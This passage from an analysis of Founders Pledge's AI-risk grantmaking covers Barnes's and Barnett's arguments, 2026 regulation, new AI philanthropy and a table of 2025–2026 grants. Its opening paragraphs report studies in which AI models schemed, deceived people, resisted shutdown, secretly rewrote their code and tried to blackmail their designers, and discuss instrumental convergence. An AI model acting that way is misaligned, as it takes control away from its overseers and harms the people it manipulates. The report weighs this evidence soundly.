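Some later findings are evidence against his view. Gruetzemacher cites research showing that AI systems have schemed, deceived people and resisted shutdown. Coefficient Giving mentions models that secretly rewrote their code or tried to blackmail their designers. No one is known to have trained these models to preserve themselves.

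The findings don't refute him, though. The blackmail and the rewriting of code took place in artificial tests, and none of the behaviour shows a lasting desire for resources. A model may resist shutdown only because it has a task to finish. But the theory of instrumental convergence predicts this, since a system that is switched off can't finish its task, whether or not it values its own existence.

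Whether the evidence on shutdown counts against Barnett's prediction depends on what his exception for "specific fine-tuning" covers. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model may learn from this to seek the reward itself or to get around obstacles, including restrictions its developers set. If the exception covers this ordinary training, the evidence doesn't contradict his prediction, but the prediction isn't very reassuring, because every company trains its models that way. If he meant only training aimed at self-preservation, the evidence does count against it. The evidence doesn't test his broader claim that an AI with its own goals might prefer trade to crime, because few systems have yet had the chance to choose between them on any scale.

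### The premises in late 2026

Barnes's claims about timing and danger look stronger than they did in 2024. Martin reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos can break into computer networks on its own, and can find and exploit security flaws faster and more reliably than most human specialists. Coefficient Giving notes that GPT-5 reached OpenAI's internal "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse. These dangers come from people using AI and are easier to demonstrate than the danger of a takeover, so a donor who rejects everything Barnes wrote about power-seeking could still accept much of his case.

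In 2024 Founders Pledge complained that governments had failed to act decisively, a premise that now needs revision. Since then the EU has given its AI Office binding powers to enforce rules on the most advanced models. Those powers were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for the government to test new models' cyber capabilities, with developers voluntarily giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. Martin thinks that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond, whatever their politics, but that it is still unclear whether the response is adequate.

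He doubts that it is, because the agencies are small and have to rely on outside experts even for their basic duties. He warns that without better tests, official requirements will create an appearance of safety. He also reports that political support for the UK's AI Security Institute has weakened. So Barnes was right that governments were short of capacity, but a donor in 2026 can help existing agencies, which is a more definite task than persuading governments to care.

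There is also some evidence of regulatory capture. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. Lobbying may not be the main obstacle to regulation. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. A government might therefore hesitate to slow the industry even without lobbying.

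The supply of money has changed most. A forum post called *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) puts worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. It cites a model by the economist Charles Jones which implies that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much, or about $300 billion to $1.5 trillion, even if only people alive today are counted. The model estimates how much spending the danger would justify, but a donor with $100,000 also needs to know whether there are good projects and people to run them. Many in the field consider talent scarcer than money.

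Much larger donors have since appeared. *Resilience in the age of AI* says the OpenAI Foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over the next year, and $25 billion in later years in AI resilience and in curing disease. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to philanthropy, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026). Only part of this money will go to AI safety. But if a tenth of the $25 billion does, it will be about 25 times what the world spent on AI safety in 2024, and some of the projects that Barnes thought would go unfunded will get funding without Founders Pledge.

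These fortunes come from the companies whose behaviour worried Barnes. A group that audits OpenAI or campaigns for stricter rules on Anthropic may not want this money, and may not get it. His argument that independent donors must fund such work is as strong as it was in 2024.

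## Where Founders Pledge sends money against AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Barnes's report picked out four kinds of work for donors to fund, and Founders Pledge recommended one organisation for each. Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund has since put about $2 million into AI. The four organisations received none of the Fund's 2025 money, but two of them received about half of its AI spending in the first half of 2026.

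### The four areas and the recommended organisations

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was the choice for global resilience, the Institute for Law and AI for government capacity, the Effective Institutions Project for coordination among major players, and FAR.AI for technical safety research. Founders Pledge had evaluated all four and recommended them for more funding.

Resilience measures are for when prevention fails. Founders Pledge wants contingency plans for AI, which it compares to pandemic planning and nuclear war games. Shutting down a dangerous system can be hard because a company may run it in several data centres, and banks or hospitals may depend on it. Someone has to decide beforehand who can order the shutdown, which operators must obey, and how customers will manage without the system.

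Founders Pledge also counts general disaster preparedness as resilience, because better defences against pandemics or nuclear war would leave a hostile AI with fewer weaknesses to exploit. A donor who doubts that an AI will try to take over has reason to prefer this work to a shutdown mechanism, because preparedness would be useful even without a takeover attempt and a shutdown mechanism would be much less useful.

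The Fund's clearest resilience grant was $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could see more of what AI companies are building, recognise early warnings, and contain an incident together with the company responsible. The grant also pays for CNAS to make recommendations, which officials would still have to adopt.

CLTR, the recommended organisation in this area, is a British think tank that has advised senior officials on AI and biosecurity for several years. Its 2026 grant of $100,000 was not for that advisory work but for large opinion polls, press work and shared messages among groups that support AI safety, to protect the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release. CLTR's newsroom has already placed stories in *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* and on BBC Radio. Founders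 Pledge argues that defending the institute now costs far less than rebuilding it later. That is probably true, but the grant is worthwhile only if the institute is in real danger and if polls and newspaper stories can influence the government, and Founders Pledge doesn't estimate how likely either is.

The Institute for Law and AI is a group of legal researchers who study how governments can regulate AI. Barnes's view that governments lack expertise is a reason to fund such a group, since a few specialists can advise on many laws. The Fund's 2026 grants for government capacity, however, went to people who test models. Apart Research received $200,000 to measure how well models manipulate people, for the EU AI Office. Founders Pledge dates its half of that grant to June 2026, and the Office's enforcement powers were due on 2 August, so Apart had about two months at most to use the money before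 then. A large foundation might well have taken longer than that to approve the grant.

A smaller grant of $63,000 went to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI. The same model can get different scores on the same test because testers don't record the conditions. The coalition wrote a common format for recording them, and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, has adopted it. The grant pays for a public dashboard of results. This is the easiest of the Fund's AI grants to check, because anyone can see whether the dashboard exists and whether officials use it.

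By "major players" Barnes meant mainly governments and AI companies. The Effective Institutions Project works on how powerful institutions make decisions, which fits that description, but neither it nor the Institute for Law and AI received anything from the Fund in 2025 or the first half of 2026. The Fund has supported coordination mostly through talks between countries. In 2026 it also gave about $300,000 to Future Matters, a Berlin organisation that runs coordination groups for roughly 130 organisations in AI policy and biosecurity. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, dozens of these organisations each worked out a response alone, and some contradicted one another in public. Better coordination might prevent that, but it might also lead all the organisations to make the same mistake.

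FAR.AI received the largest grant, $500,000. Its earlier test of Gemini had led Google to change the model, which is better evidence than most other grantees can offer. The grant pays for further manipulation tests, which FAR.AI is developing for a consortium that serves the EU AI Office.

### Technical work against governance

Only one of the four areas is technical, and the grants focus even more on governance than the report does. None of the Fund's ten grants in 2025 went to technical safety research. In 2026 it put $763,000, about two-thirds of its AI money, into testing models, but mainly so that regulators could use the results. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* describes the aim as connecting technical research to policy.

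A small funder has a good reason to choose this. AI companies already employ safety researchers, and they gain commercially when a model does what its users ask. They gain much less from an outsider's test that embarrasses them. But tests only find faults. If nobody knows how to build a very capable system that is safe, a regulator with excellent tests can do little more than block its release, and a company in a country without such a regulator may release a similar one. A donor who thinks alignment is the hard part should therefore want more research on it than the Fund has paid for.

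When Founders Pledge announced the Fund's launch, it said the Fund would support field-building, meaning spending that brings people and organisations into a field. Founders Pledge doesn't list field-building as a separate area, but three of the 2025 grants include some. They pay for AI teaching for arms control specialists, a journalist's fellowship, and technical expertise on AI and biology for the US government.

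A small donor who wants to train more people in AI safety would be adding to work that much larger funders already pay for. In June 2025, Good Ventures, a foundation that Coefficient Giving advises on grants, gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and about $955,000 for AI safety bootcamps run by ML4Good. The BlueDot grant alone was about seven times what the Fund had given to all causes by the end of that year.

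### The Fund's grants

Founders Pledge spent little on AI in its early work on catastrophic risks. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists grants that staff recommended to outside donors, including $200,000 in September 2023 for nuclear talks between the United States and China, and $2.5 million in January 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment's Averting Armageddon project. The Fund and six members also gave $550,000 to help start Global Shield, which lobbies governments to prepare for all kinds of catastrophes.

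In 2024 the Fund helped design a $429,000 forum at the US National Academy of Sciences for people who run unofficial talks between the great powers. Work on AI grew at the end of that year, when the Fund and a group of donors gave the Carnegie Endowment $300,000 to study the AI race between the United States and China. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, Carnegie will advise officials and AI companies and hold unofficial talks on the most extreme risks. Founders Pledge was worried about a November 2024 report that urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence first.

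The table lists all ten of the Fund's grants from 2025, as reported in Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, and the five AI grants that Martin described for the first half of 2026.

| Year | Recipient | Purpose | Sum | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | CNAS | Talks on AI between the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | $250,000 | AI |
| 2025 | INHR | US–China talks on advanced AI and biosecurity | $200,000 | AI |
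| 2025 | Institute for Progress | Expertise on AI and biosecurity for the US government | $150,000 | AI |
| 2025 | Institute for Security and Technology | Planning US–China talks on superintelligence | $140,000 | AI |
| 2025 | Arms Control Negotiation Academy | Teaching arms control specialists about AI | $100,000 | AI |
| 2025 | Tarbell Center | About 14 news stories on AI and one fellow's salary | $100,000 | AI |
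| 2025 | Brookings and Hoover | Briefings for US officials on US–China AI talks | $50,000 | AI |
| 2025 | James Martin Center and American Enterprise Institute | How to end a nuclear war once it has begun | $400,000 | Nuclear |
| 2025 | Pacific Forum | Talks between the US, China and Russia | $250,000 | Nuclear and great-power |
| 2025 | Inter Mediate | Private talks among nuclear experts | $40,000 | Nuclear |
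| 2026 | FAR.AI | Manipulation tests for the EU AI Office | $500,000 | AI |
| 2026 | Future Matters | Coordination among policy groups | $301,600 | AI |
| 2026 | Apart Research | Manipulation tests for the EU AI Office | $200,000 | AI |
| 2026 | CLTR | Polling and press work in the UK | $100,000 | AI |
| 2026 | EvalEval Coalition | Public dashboard of test results | $63,000 | AI |

AI accounts for $990,000 of the 2025 total, or 59%, but the categories overlap. Two of the AI grants, together worth $350,000, are also about biology, and without them the share falls to 38%. Talks between Washington and Beijing about superintelligence could equally count as great-power work, and the largest nuclear grant includes some research on how AI agents might affect a war. Founders Pledge would probably not mind the overlap, since it believes the great powers must cooperate before anyone can manage dangerous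 technology safely.

Six of the ten grants in 2025, worth $930,000 in total, supported unofficial talks, in which retired officials and other experts discuss what governments can't or won't. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists spend $1 million to $4 million a year on such talks involving the United States. If that is right, its grants made up between about a quarter and nearly all of that spending. Without this money, some of the talks would probably not take place.

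The benefit of the talks is much harder to judge. Founders Pledge reports that its support allowed American and Chinese experts on nuclear strategy to meet in person for the first time in five years, but such a meeting reduces risk only if the experts learn something new, pass it on to people in power, and persuade them to act on it. The CNAS talks have a more specific rationale, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make much of the equipment and many of the chips that advanced AI needs, and they had no regular forum for discussing the dangers of AI. Donors still have to trust that the participants in those talks will persuade people in power to act.

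The Fund is also only one route for the money. Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks* reports that members gave $30.3 million to charities working on global risks in 2023, including $9.2 million to organisations its researchers recommended. The Institute for Law and AI and the Effective Institutions Project are both absent from the table, which shows that Founders Pledge's staff found other grants more urgent when they had money to spend. The recommendations may still have had an effect, because members can give directly to either organisation.

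### Who directs the work

Christian Ruhl managed the Fund for its first years and built its programme of unofficial diplomacy. He joined Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team in June 2025, according to that foundation's *Christian Ruhl*, although Founders Pledge calls him co-lead of the Fund for 2025 and part of 2026. Libbie Prescott succeeded him and was still overseeing the Fund in May 2026. She is a molecular biologist who has served as an American diplomat and run programmes at the US National Academies, according to Founders Pledge's *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*.

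By September, however, Founders Pledge listed its research director, Matt Lerner, as head of the programme and no longer listed Prescott on the team. Martin remained the AI safety researcher. The move from diplomacy in 2025 to model testing in 2026 followed his arrival and Ruhl's departure. New European powers also gave the Fund a reason to make that move, so the staff changes do not fully explain it.

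### What the next dollar adds

In 2025 the Fund received $8.25 million and granted $1.68 million, about a fifth of that. On 3 December it held $7.46 million. It contributed about $965,000 to the 2026 AI grants in the table, or 13% of that balance, and other donors in the Founders Pledge community added $200,000. The Fund could have paid for all five grants several times over, so a person who gave to it in late 2025 did not make any of them possible.

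Founders Pledge answers that it will spend the vast majority of the balance in the coming quarters and needs reserves to act quickly in a crisis. Both points are reasonable, and a larger balance could also allow bigger and longer grants. But a donor who wants to know what the next $10,000 will do would learn more by asking an organisation such as the EvalEval Coalition what it can't yet afford.

Outside evaluation offers little help with the decision. Giving What We Can used to recommend the Fund because Founders Pledge managed it, but later limited its list to recommendations from evaluators it had examined itself. The Fund therefore lost its recommendation, though no one had found fault with its AI grants. By contrast, Giving What We Can did check the Global Health and Development Fund's grants.

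The wealth of AI founders makes the calculation harder. Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) values the charitable pledge by Anthropic's co-founders at $112 billion, though they can withdraw it and its value depends on the share price. If they gave 1% of that sum to AI safety over ten years, they would provide $112 million a year, about as much as the whole world spent on it in 2024. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours AI safety as a cause, so 1% may be too low. Anthropic also matches employees' donations by up to three to one, so an AI safety group could receive $4 for every dollar an employee gives.

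In October 2026 the company also said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if stockholders agreed. The stake would be worth about $50 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. The company has said little about what the fund will support, but Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the fund will exclude lobbying and political giving. They also quote Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, who welcomed the commitment but found it too abstract to discuss.

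For a small donor, this weakens the case for giving to large, uncontroversial AI safety groups, which the new philanthropists are likely to find first. The case remains largely intact for political work, independent scrutiny, and work that needs money before the new philanthropists start making grants. Such work can be cheap to support. The Fund's grant to CLTR, for example, was less than half a percent of what Good Ventures gave BlueDot.

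Founders Pledge presents itself as a funder for these gaps. It says that large funders can be too slow, too constrained by politics or "too closely associated with specific actors", and calls its own independence "a strategic asset". Its programme description comes no closer than this to addressing conflicts of interest, which are a fair concern. A member's pledge is worth more when the member's company is worth more, so a rule that slowed an AI company down could reduce what its founder gives to charity. The Founders Pledge website features David Silver, who runs Ineffable Intelligence and works on building superintelligence. David Goldberg, the founder and president of Founders Pledge, wrote about the new donors with the head of GiveDirectly in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (Allardice and Goldberg, 2026). Its headline describes the system those donors are entering as "broken".

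Nothing in the Fund's grants so far suggests that it has protected AI companies. It pays FAR.AI, for example, to develop tests that a regulator can use against them. It would be harder for the Fund to stay impartial if an AI founder became one of Founders Pledge's main supporters and a group campaigning to restrict that founder's company asked the Fund for money. Founders Pledge could prepare for this by publishing how much of its income comes from people with a stake in AI companies, and by keeping those people out of decisions on such grants.

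Its independence from the largest funders also has limits. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, lists $5 million in grants to Founders Pledge, made between 2020 and 2023 and for a later project to multiply donations. Founders Pledge's *Latest news* announces another $4 million in April 2025. That money supports the organisation rather than the Fund's grants, but it helps pay the staff who choose them. In September 2026 the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* reported that Coefficient Giving had raised a pledge to $1 billion, "banking on an AI windfall".
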